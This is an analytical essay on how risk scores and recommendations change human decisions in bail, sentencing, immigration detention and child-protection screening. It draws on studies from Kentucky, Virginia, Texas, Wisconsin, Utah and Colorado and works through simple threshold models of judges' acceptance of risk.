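Albright's explanation is cover. After June 2011, a judge could answer criticism of a release by saying that the legislature had recommended it.

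McLaughlin and Spiess call preferences of this general kind *recommendation-dependent*. To see how their model works, suppose a judge can make two mistakes. The judge can demand money from a defendant who would have behaved well, which is a loss to the judge of, say, 1 unit, or release a defendant who then misses court or commits a crime, which is a loss of 4 units. For simplicity, assume that anyone who has to pay bail stays in jail.

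Without a recommendation, the judge's threshold follows the formula B/(B + H) from the programmer example, where B is now the 1 unit saved by not demanding money needlessly and H is the 4 units lost if a release goes wrong:

p* = 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

The judge therefore releases anyone whose perceived risk is below 20%.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a penalty for mistakes made against advice. If the tool recommends money bail, and the judge releases a defendant who goes on to commit a crime, the judge suffers the usual 4 units and perhaps 2 more for ignoring the warning. The threshold falls:

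p* = 1 / (1 + 4 + 2) = 14.3%

If the tool recommends release, and the judge needlessly demands money, the extra penalty might be 0.5 units. The threshold rises:

p* = (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 4) = 27.3%

Four defendants would then fare as follows:

| Perceived risk | No recommendation | Money bail recommended | Release recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Release | Release | Release |
| 17% | Release | Money bail | Release |
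| 23% | Money bail | Money bail | Release |
| 30% | Money bail | Money bail | Money bail |

The judge perceives the same risk for each defendant in all three columns. That perceived risk already includes anything the judge has learned from the tool, so only the penalties can explain why the two middle defendants get different decisions.

The extra penalty can be external, such as an audit or public backlash after a deviation, or it can be psychological. McLaughlin and Spiess point to prospect theory, in which people compare outcomes with a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. If the recommended action becomes the judge's reference point, a mistake made by departing from it feels worse than the same mistake made by following it.

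If 1 and 4 are also the true harms to society, these penalties make decisions worse, because the judge sometimes sets aside good private information to agree with the tool. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that a designer should issue a recommendation less often when people are reluctant to ignore it, and should sometimes issue none. But Kentucky's legislature thought judges were already too strict, so a penalty or a discount that pushes judges towards release can bring their decisions closer to what the legislature wants.

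The model fits Kentucky a little awkwardly, though. In it, judges become more lenient because they are penalized for needless strictness, which hardly anyone can see in a bail court. As McKay notes, it is impossible to observe whether someone held in jail would have come to court. A judge therefore has little reason to fear blame for jailing someone needlessly. Albright's version avoids this problem because the recommendation lowers the penalty for a release that goes wrong. If that penalty falls from 4 units to 3, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

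If judges fear visible mistakes, they should also find it harder to ignore a recommendation to be strict than one to be lenient. Ignoring a strict recommendation can lead to a crime and leave a record of the advice the judge rejected, while ignoring a lenient one leaves someone in jail who may or may not have been dangerous.

### The evidence for cover

Albright's direct evidence that recommendations shield judges from blame is anecdotal. During New York's bail reforms, judges often announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law required it. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, people called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment. A school therapist asked how anyone could let a person go after a tool had rated that person high risk. These stories show that people think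 about blame when they decide whether to follow a tool, but not how much of the 15-point rise in lenient bail this explains.

Elections are a better test because they change how much a judge has to fear from a mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. We would expect this if judges feared blame for ignoring a warning. But Stevenson and Doleac cite research showing that judges tend to pass harsher sentences as an election approaches even without a tool, so some of the extra compliance may be harshness that happened to agree with the recommendation.

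Override rates from different courts are also inconclusive. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) cites one setting in which judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations, although the argument about visible mistakes implies that they should override strict recommendations less than lenient ones. Judges there may have been inclined to be lenient, or the tool may have recommended detention for people whom judges could see were safe.

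The Verge's *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want* describes interviews with judges by Sino Esthappan, a graduate student at Northwestern University. On his account, a score mostly helps judges justify decisions they already want to make. This would help explain the wide differences between Kentucky's judges. A judge who wants to release a defendant but fears bad press can point to a recommendation for release, while a judge who thinks moderate-risk defendants belong in jail until they pay bail has little use for it.

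Other explanations also fit Albright's results. Judges now had to give a reason for demanding money, and some may have found it easier not to demand it. Others may have complied because they thought judges should respect a legislature's recommendations, or because the debate over the law persuaded them that jailing people before trial does more harm than they had believed. Each explanation would raise the acceptance threshold without any change in blame. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with recommendations making mistakes less damaging to judges. The abstract on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis website refers more broadly to "the cost of certain decisions", which could include the effort of giving a reason.

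We can be fairly confident, then, that the recommendation changed how much risk Kentucky's judges would accept. A plausible reason is that judges expected less blame for decisions that followed it, but nobody has measured how much blame they expected before and after the law.

### Immigration officers who lost the option of release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers decide whether to detain people facing deportation, made a change in the opposite direction. Its software scored each person's danger to the public and risk of flight, then recommended detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On June 5, 2017, ICE stopped the software from recommending release. The agency told reporters it did this to align the tool with an executive order on immigration enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend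 Detention* (2018).

Hausman compared decisions shortly before and after that date and found that the release rate fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode the tool's detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though it now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone against the tool's advice.

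The recommendation became less informative about any one person once the tool recommended detention for nearly everyone. If the officers had treated it purely as a summary of the evidence, they should have noticed this and overridden it much more often.

The fall in releases looks like the Kentucky result in reverse, but Hausman's study can't isolate the effect of the recommendation as Albright's can. In Kentucky, a score of 13 meant the same thing in May 2011 as it did in July, whereas ICE changed how it calculated flight-risk scores when it removed the release option. An officer who detained more people after June 5 may have been following the new advice, which would be a fall in the acceptance threshold, or may have believed a higher score, which would be a rise in perceived risk. Hausman says that the data do not show how much each contributed. ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by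 two thirds.

Officers also have less freedom than judges. Before the change, they overrode release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that this might reflect their lack of independence, since supervisors can reverse their decisions. The software's recommendations reflected what managers had made clear they wanted, so officers may have complied more to obey their employer than to protect themselves from public criticism.

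### Should an effect of cover fade?

The protection that Albright describes should last as long as the recommendation does, since a judge could point to the legislature as easily in 2015 as in 2011. If that protection caused the rise in lenient bail, it is unclear why more than half of the rise disappeared.

The overall release rate fell below its level before the law, but the rate of release without money bail was still above its old level at the start of 2016, with somewhat less than half of the 13-point gain left. If the recommendation had simply stopped working, both rates should have returned to their old levels. The overall rate must therefore have fallen partly for other reasons, such as a riskier mix of defendants or higher bail amounts. This makes the bail figures a better guide to how the recommendation's effect changed, and they suggest that it weakened but did not disappear.

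Judges may have learned from the results. Missed court dates and pretrial crime went up after the law, and a judge who saw released defendants get into trouble would have had reason to raise their estimate of the risk. They would then have granted lenient bail less often, even with the same risk threshold and the same protection from blame. Alternatively, judges may have found that the recommendation protected them less than they expected. They are elected, and voters who read about a crime by a released defendant may blame the judge whatever the legislature recommended.

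Judges may also have paid attention to the new law at first and then come to treat it as routine. They could override it with a few words on the phone, and the procedure made this no harder with repetition. The Intercept quotes Stevenson as saying judges were "going back to their prior ways". Ashley Spalding of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a research group, also told the magazine that judges were overriding the tool's findings. The center's report *Disparate Justice* found that nearly 60% of cases in the state were still subject to money bail.

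Kentucky also replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013. This could have weakened the effect if judges trusted the new levels less, or if "moderate" came to describe a different group of people. The change also explains why Albright's data stop in June 2013. That study shows that the recommendation worked for two years, but it can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score after that, when most of the fading may have happened.

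The immigration case suggests that advice can influence decisions for longer when someone enforces it. Homeland Security Today reports an inspector general's finding that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, five years after ICE removed the release option, the agency released only about 3% of the 339,478 people its tool recommended detaining. The comparison with Kentucky is loose because detention is the cautious choice, and because an ICE officer's superiors could reverse a release, whereas a Kentucky judge could override the tool with two words.

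Stevenson and Doleac make a similar point about incentives using New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, and both governors in office around the time of the reform supported it, whereas Kentucky's judges have to win elections. But New Jersey changed much more than its risk tool, so the contrast doesn't show that appointed judges follow recommendations for longer.

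Records for each judge would help to choose between these explanations. If the recommendations came to offer judges less protection from blame, lenient bail should have dropped most after a local defendant on lenient bail committed a well-publicized crime, and most among judges close to an election. If judges learned from outcomes, each should have responded to what happened with the defendants they had released themselves. If the recommendations lost their novelty, lenient bail should have declined gradually, with little connection to publicized crimes, elections or the judge's own past defendants.

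Whatever the cause, the drift was the opposite of what normalization would produce. Kentucky's judges spent years releasing more moderate-risk defendants without money bail than before. If exposure alone made a risk seem ordinary, they should have become steadily more willing to do this, but they went back to requiring money bail.

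## Courts in Virginia, Texas and Wisconsin

Researchers have also studied risk scores in other states' courts and run randomized trials in Wisconsin and Utah. Judges in these states received the score and the recommendation together, so it is harder than in Kentucky to tell whether they changed their view of the risk or their willingness to accept it.

### Felony sentences in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the state set out to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and its new sentencing commission designed a risk score to choose which ones. Courts across the state began using the score on July 1, 2002. It applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who have no violent record and would otherwise go to jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines.

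A probation officer or prosecutor adds up the points on a worksheet and, if the total is below the cut-off, checks a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet, just under the guideline sentence. The commission originally set the cut-off so that the lowest-scoring 25% would fall below it. This is a recommendation for *diversion*, which means probation or another sentence without jail for someone facing jail, and probation or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison. The judge can find the score on a later page, but only as a point total, without a probability of reoffending.

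Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated. In the revised estimates for 9,404 defendants, in the *Online Appendix* by Stevenson and Doleac (2023), those just above the cut-off also received sentences 1.75 months longer, against an average of about 10.7 months. This is a label effect like the one in Kentucky.

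Paperwork may explain some of it. A Virginia judge who departs from the guidelines must justify the sentence in writing. When the box is checked, diversion counts as following the guidelines, so the judge doesn't have to justify it. Above the cut-off, a judge who diverts someone must still write a justification.

Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants with other felony defendants before and after July 2002 and found almost no change in the overall chance of incarceration, which should have fallen if the box had only made diversion easier. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, an earlier brief by the same economists, reports a diversion rate of 34% before the change and 33% after it. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges apparently took a missing check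 mark as a warning, although the commission meant the score only to identify people for lighter sentences.

Something similar happened in reverse after Virginia introduced a second score, for sex offenders, in July 2001. A high score raised the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%, so the score could only allow longer sentences. Yet among people convicted of rape, the incarceration rate fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter.

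Stevenson and Doleac think the most likely reason is that a low score gives judges cover. Several judges told them it makes a lenient sentence easier to defend if the person offends again. The sex offender score only ranks people against each other, so it gave judges no reason to think these defendants were less dangerous on average. If judges had only updated their beliefs about risk, lower estimates for some defendants should have roughly balanced higher estimates for others. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Some judges may have assumed that nearly everyone convicted of rape was in the top category until they started receiving cover sheets with no box checked. Sex offenses also made up only 3% of felony cases, so the estimate is based on a fairly small group.

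### Leniency towards young defendants

Virginia's nonviolent score adds 13 points for being under 30 and only 9 for having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult. Many judges seem to disagree with this weighting. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, whether or not the box was checked. In the revised analysis, the younger defendants' sentences were about 24% shorter, and still about 23% shorter after Stevenson and Doleac accounted for the judge and added a second, more detailed estimate of each person's risk.

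Different acceptance thresholds could produce this gap. Suppose a judge values sparing an older defendant jail at 2 units and puts the harm of a new crime at 20. The judge would then choose jail when the risk of a new crime is above 2/20, or 10%. If the judge considers a 20-year-old less blameworthy and more easily harmed by jail, sparing that defendant might be worth 4 units, which gives a threshold of 20%. If both defendants have a 15% risk, the judge jails the older one but not the younger one, despite estimating both risks correctly.

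Stevenson and Doleac favor this interpretation because courts have a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy, but they can't rule out that judges underestimate how often young people reoffend. The second risk estimate came from a statistical model, and judges could perceive the risk quite differently.

The score still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the relative increase was 15 points.

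### Reoffending and the decline in use

The share of eligible defendants convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about 0.8 percentage points from a base of about 19%, a change small enough to be due to chance, even though moving jail time from low-scoring to high-scoring people should have prevented some crime. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in the published version of the study that the score did not detectably improve public safety.

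Leniency towards the young may be one reason, since youth is among the best predictors of reoffending. Another is that the score predicts poorly. If we pick one person who reoffends and one who doesn't, the reoffender will have the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A machine-learning model with much more information reached only 59%. A judge could reasonably give such a score little weight.

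The score's influence also faded. The difference in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, had shrunk by fiscal years 2004–2005, and was too small to distinguish from zero in most later periods. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35–40% in later years, up to 2017. Part of this drop may be due to a change in who counted as low risk. The commission raised the cut-off in 2004, and by 2016 about 46% of eligible offenders scored below it, according to *Judging Risk*, a study in the *California Law Review*.

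Judges had little reason to keep following the recommendation. They could give a low-risk defendant the ordinary guideline sentence without explaining why, because that sentence still counted as compliant. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score, while 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience. One skeptical judge told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges don't control every sentence, though, because almost nine in ten felony convictions come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor has already negotiated.

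### Bail in Travis County, Texas

Travis County, which includes Austin, began assigning risk scores to nearly everyone it arrested on January 14, 2013. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, used a regression discontinuity design based on booking date, comparing people booked into jail just before that day with people booked just after it. The county had not publicized the date, so hardly anyone could have timed an arrest around the change.

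A pretrial officer calculated the score from six facts, including the person's age, job, drug use and missed court dates, and classed the person as low, moderate or high risk. The officer often also recommended release or detention, and gave the judge any recommendation for release.

| Outcome | Change after January 14, 2013 |
|---|---|
| Released without having to pay | up 3 to 5 points |
| Held for more than two days before the case ended | down about 3 points |
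| Arrested for a new nonviolent crime before trial | up about 1 point, possibly by chance |
| Arrested for a new violent crime before trial | no increase |

Only about 80% of people received a score after the change. If the policy affected only them, its effect on their bonds was about 4 to 6 points. The estimates were two to three times larger for poor defendants, but this difference could also be due to chance. To check the main results, Sloan and colleagues repeated the analysis with 910 earlier dates on which nothing had happened. About 98% of these dates produced a smaller effect on bonds than the real date did.

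The effect on bonds lasted only about two months. Sloan and colleagues treat this finding as suggestive, because their design is reliable only close to the date of the change. They note that judges and staff received training around the launch and may have paid less attention to the scores as the novelty wore off.

Kentucky's judges may have become stricter after seeing what released defendants did, but that is unlikely to have happened in Travis County. Two months is too short for many cases to finish, and no single judge would notice a one-point rise in nonviolent arrests. Fading novelty is a better explanation there. It also fits the early decline in Virginia, where a judge would have to wait years to learn whether sentences had prevented crime.

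### One judge in Wisconsin

From 2017 to 2019, court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave the judge a printout of the Public Safety Assessment in every even-numbered case and withheld it in every odd-numbered one. This tool, which Kentucky adopted in 2013, rates a person's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags some people for risk of violence. The printout also recommended either cash bail or a *signature bond*, a signed promise to return to court.

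*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 1,891 cases from the first year and found that the printout had little overall effect. The judge granted signature bonds in 74.8% of cases without the printout and 74.4% with it.

The same judge decided both groups of cases, so the difference between them can't come from one group having a stricter judge. But the trial measured only one person's reaction to the tool, and another judge might react differently. Raji and Liu's concern about habits carrying over between the two halves of a trial also applies here, and such carryover would make the measured effect too small.

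In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the printout raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation from 69.9% to 75.5%. Their counts show that the judge became more lenient when the printout recommended a signature bond and stricter when it recommended cash bail. These two changes nearly cancelled out, leaving no overall effect.

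To find out whether the judge's decisions became more accurate, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake. The judge can give a signature bond to someone who goes on to commit a crime, or demand cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but randomization offers a way around this. Let G be the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. The share who needlessly face cash bail is then G minus the share who receive a signature bond and do behave well:

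error rate = (signature bond, new crime) + G − (signature bond, no new crime)

G should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other. In Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes, the error rate was 22.4% + G − 52.4% without the printout and 21.3% + G − 53.1% with it. The rate with the printout was less than 2 points lower, with a margin of error of about 7 points. In their fuller analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates. They also found that following every recommendation would have been less accurate than the judge's own decisions, mainly because it would have led to more needless cash bail.

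These are interim results, and the complete trial covered 30 months of cases.

### A larger trial in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the same assessment with 9,855 defendants in four Utah counties. Judges there make the first bail decision online, without a hearing. They see the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever they find in their own search of criminal records, so a judge given a risk assessment has less other information to weigh against it than in a courtroom.

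Showing judges the assessment raised the share of defendants released without cash bail from 18.3% to 23.6%, far more than chance would explain. About 16% of defendants were arrested for a new crime within two years when judges didn't see the assessment and about 17% when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Imai and colleagues find that the case for showing the assessment generally gets stronger the more harm one assumes cash bail does.

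The two trials can be compared by working out how often judges released people without cash bail under each recommendation:

| Court | Recommendation | Released, assessment withheld | Released, assessment shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County | Cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Utah | Release without conditions on money | 20% | 28% |
| Utah | Something stricter | 15% | 16% |

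The direction of the overall effect depends on what judges would have done without the assessment. The Dane County judge moved towards the recommendation in both rows, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Judges in Utah and Kentucky were much stricter than the assessment, and the main change was that they released more of the people it favored releasing.

Neither trial distinguishes between a change in how risky judges thought a defendant was and a change in how much risk they would accept. The printout included the defendant's criminal history along with the scores and the recommendation. A judge who saw a short record might have thought the defendant was safer, or might have kept the same view of the defendant but felt better protected by the recommendation.

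### Different thresholds or different risk estimates?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied why judges override an algorithm's recommendations. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of their work, describes bail decisions in a US city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

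Judges who overrode about half of the warnings may still have been influenced by them. In the Dane County trial, the judge overrode 11% of the lenient recommendations and 48% of the strict ones when given the printout. Without it, the judge's decisions would have conflicted with 15% and 57% of them. An override rate therefore mostly measures how far a judge's habits differ from the tool's recommendations.

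A judge who overrides a recommendation to detain may accept more risk than the tool's designers do, or may think the defendant is safer than the score suggests. Angelova and colleagues separate these possibilities by holding the number of releases constant. Suppose a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants and the algorithm recommends releasing only 70. They raise the algorithm's releases to 80 by taking the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 16 of the judge's 80 commit crimes or miss court, and only 14 of the algorithm's 80 do, the judge's extra failures must come from releasing different people, since both groups are the same size.

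Some of the algorithm's 80 will be people whom the judge detained, so researchers have to estimate how they would have behaved if released. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, studies of this type rely on cases reaching judges more or less at random, so that stricter and more lenient judges see similar defendants. The additional people whom lenient judges release show how such defendants behave.

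At the same release rate, defendants released by the judges had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than defendants chosen by the algorithm would have had. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, reports that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and that most made overrides no better than random ones.

This does not prove that those judges misjudged the risk. Virginia's judges would also do badly on this test, because they knowingly spare young people with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have overestimated judges' prediction mistakes for this reason. The method adjusts for differences in how many people judges release, but a judge who applies different thresholds to different kinds of defendants will still seem to choose the wrong people.

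There is some evidence of real mistakes, however. The weaker judges became stricter after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release. Their release rate for other people fell by as much as 12 percentage points over the following work periods, while the better judges showed no such pattern. Leniency toward young defendants can't explain this change, but the judges could have changed their threshold for acceptable risk rather than misjudged the risks. If a frightened judge lowered that threshold from 30% to 10% for a week, the judge might detain someone with a 12% risk after releasing someone with a 28% risk the week before. An algorithm with a steady threshold would do better at the same overall release rate, even if the judge estimated every risk perfectly.

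Several of these results fit Sino Esthappan's interview-based account that judges cite a score mainly when it supports the decision they already prefer. Virginia's judges followed fewer than half of the diversion recommendations and were lenient with young defendants whatever the score. In Utah, recommendations to release changed decisions much more than stricter ones did, although judges already demanded cash from 85% of the defendants with stricter recommendations and so had little room to become harsher.

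Still, a score that judges use only as a justification can change what happens to people. In Virginia, a judge inclined towards leniency could cite a checked box in one case but not in another where the score was one point higher.

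## Child protection workers shown a score from 1 to 20

Child protection agencies in the United States handle about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect each year and can't visit every family. Social workers have minutes to decide which reports to investigate, using what the caller said and the agency's records. If they investigate, someone visits the home and talks to the family; otherwise, the family often never learns that anyone reported them.

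Some agencies now give child protection workers a risk score from 1 to 20. Accepting a risk means deciding not to investigate a family. As with bail, the cautious choice can also do harm, because an investigation can be intrusive and traumatic.

### Removal is not the same as harm

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together*, tested one of these tools in a large Colorado county. It predicts whether child protection services will remove a child from home and place them in foster care within two years. The developers chose this outcome because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own data. But removal is an official decision, so this outcome misses some children whose harm no official discovers.

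The tool also doesn't use the report the workers are considering. It relies mostly on the household's past contact with child protection. A child with no history could therefore get a very low score even if the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate, and a child with a long history could score 20 even if the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

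The score is still informative about harm. Among children whose scores the workers never saw, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment.

Even a perfect prediction of harm would not be enough to decide whether to investigate, because the decision also depends on how much a visit would help. Suppose one child has a 20% risk of serious harm, but an investigator visited last month and another visit would lower the risk only to 19%. A visit would cut a second child's risk from 8% to 4%. A team with time for one visit should choose the second child, although an observer who saw only the risks might conclude that the team accepts a 20% risk of harm but not an 8% risk. Grimon and Mills think workers may have reasoned partly this way. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the year before the new report.

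### A randomized trial in Colorado

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met on weekday mornings to discuss new reports. After hearing a report read aloud, the team looked up the family in the tool, which showed scores only for about half of the families, chosen at random. Families normally stayed in the same group if someone reported them again.

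The screen most prominently showed the highest score among the children in the household. It also showed the chance of removal at each score, which was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. The tool made no recommendation. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, but they seem to have discussed only the score, not the percentage.

| Outcome | Score hidden | Score available |
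|---|---|---|
| Children whose families the team investigated | about 30% | about 30% |
| Later hospital admissions with an injury, per 100 children | 16.6 | 13.2 |
| Investigated children found to have an injury | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Injury admissions fell by about 21%. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. An index that combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills did not decide in advance how to combine the six measures, but several other methods gave similar results. The trial was too small to show whether the number of removals changed.

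### Which families the teams investigated instead

Whether a child's score was high or low, teams that saw the score were roughly as likely to investigate as teams that didn't. The teams with the score must therefore have chosen differently among children with similar scores.

Teams seem to have made better choices when they could see the score. Investigators found injuries on a larger share of the children they visited, and they normally didn't know the score, so they probably weren't just looking harder. The children whom teams did not investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards. This change was most striking among children with a score of 20, whose later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score and 0.1 above when they could. A rule forcing teams to investigate every child with a 20 might have prevented a good deal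 of harm before the tool was introduced, but would have prevented much less afterwards.

Showing the score also seems to have narrowed a racial gap. Among children with below-median scores, teams that didn't see the score were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. The gap nearly vanished when teams saw the score. Some of these groups contained only about two dozen children, so the exact figures are unreliable.

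Grimon and Mills looked in the teams' notes for why the score improved decisions that did not follow it. When the score was available, the notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and also about 4 points more likely to contain words such as "new" or "prior". Perhaps the score summed up the family's history and left workers free to ask what had changed. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

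A reminder to check the tool probably did not improve children's outcomes by itself. For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, workers looked for the score but couldn't see it because of a temporary problem, and these children fared no better than the control group. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any score, high or low, would have drawn workers' attention to the family's history.

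### Capacity and the steady investigation rate

Grimon and Mills suggest that legal duties, budgets and time left little room for the number of investigations to change. Those limits could keep the total steady, but they don't explain why the rate was the same in both groups, which shared one agency's resources. Suppose a county can investigate 30 of 100 reports, and half of the reports come with scores. If the scores alarmed the teams, they could investigate 20 of the reports with scores and 10 of the others. In the trial, they did the equivalent of investigating 15 from each group.

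If investigations of scored families had displaced investigations of unscored ones, teams should have investigated fewer unscored families on days when more of the other reports had scores. Grimon and Mills found no sign of this, although their estimates are imprecise.

Something besides capacity must therefore have kept the two rates similar. The law decides some cases regardless of the score. The scores may also have raised workers' estimates of risk for some families and lowered them for about as many others. Or workers may have had a rough idea of what share of families should get a visit, just as participants in the loan experiment seemed to reject a steady share of applicants even though they could approve as many as they wanted. Nobody asked the workers how risky they thought each family was, so the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

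When a tool is introduced for every case at once, an agency's capacity better explains an unchanged investigation rate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they began using a score in 2016. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) attribute this to the agency investigating as many cases as its resources allow.

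### Teams in Douglas County talk about their scores

Another Colorado county, Douglas, began a randomized trial of a similar tool in February 2019, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the tool's developers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics. When the developers scored old reports, they found that workers had declined to investigate many of the highest-scoring children and had investigated many of the lowest-scoring ones (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2020), so there seemed to be plenty of room for improvement.

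Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated the trial, in which only some teams could see the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no less likely to leave low-risk ones alone. Grimon and Mills add that discussions became slightly shorter, and that the trial was too small to detect effects on the children, partly because of disruption from the pandemic.

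The small shift towards caution could have come from a higher estimate of the risk or a lower threshold for acting on it. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that workers may have become more concerned about missing a child in danger, which would mean a lower threshold.

They also analyzed transcripts of meetings recorded soon after the tool's introduction, covering 207 reports. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes per report. Those with access to the tool were told to form an initial view before opening it. The screen showed the score on a dial, next to a chart of the removal rate at each score. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance.

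Workers talked about the scores and ignored the percentages, as in the other county. They found scores near the middle unhelpful. One team was indifferent to an 8, and a worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The score is a ranking, so a middle score doesn't mean a middling chance of removal; an 8 meant a chance under 5%. Someone who took a 20 to mean near-certain removal would also have been wrong, because about two thirds of children with that score would stay at home.

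Very high and very low scores got more attention, and workers accepted them without question when they matched the team's view. When a score contradicted that view, workers usually found reasons to dismiss it. They said the tool gave too much weight to old problems, or that it could not account for a recent divorce. One team took no action on a child who scored 19 because the agency had already investigated the concerns in the family's record. Some of these objections were reasonable, since the tool did not use the current report.

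Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed in response to a high score:

- A team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a 16, one worker urged the others to reconsider some cuts that might or might not have been innocent.
- A team had decided not to open a new investigation into alleged sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a 20, one worker said "I don't feel comfortable", and the team alerted the colleagues handling that case.

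The first team may have become less sure that the child was safe. The worker in the second case may have become less willing to take a chance or may have changed their belief about the risk, and the remark fits both explanations equally well. In another meeting, workers worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision not to investigate "because of the score". That fear could lead workers to investigate at a lower level of risk, even if nobody's estimate of the risk changed.

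Two changed decisions out of 207 would be a very small effect, but only some of the reports came with a score. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant relationship between scores and decisions, but their margin of error is wide enough that a child scoring 10 points higher could still have up to about 1.8 times the odds of being investigated. The larger Colorado trial suggests that a score can improve decisions even without such a relationship.

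The score seemed to matter more in that trial, perhaps partly because its teams saw the score before they deliberated. Teams in Douglas County had already formed a view when they saw it.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to help decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the highest-risk children and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

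### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's tool came closer to making a recommendation. If a child scored 18 or more for risk of removal, the screen labeled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Workers could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

After the tool launched in August 2016, a fault made some database queries return zeros where the true values were higher. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off, and some cases got the wrong label.

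Workers investigated 66% of the cases labeled mandatory and 57% of those given that label by mistake. So they resisted the false alarms somewhat, even though this meant going to a supervisor. They may still have followed some of the mistaken labels, because 57% is well above the overall investigation rate of 45%. But the wrongly labeled families probably had fairly high true scores, so workers might have investigated many of them anyway.

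Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

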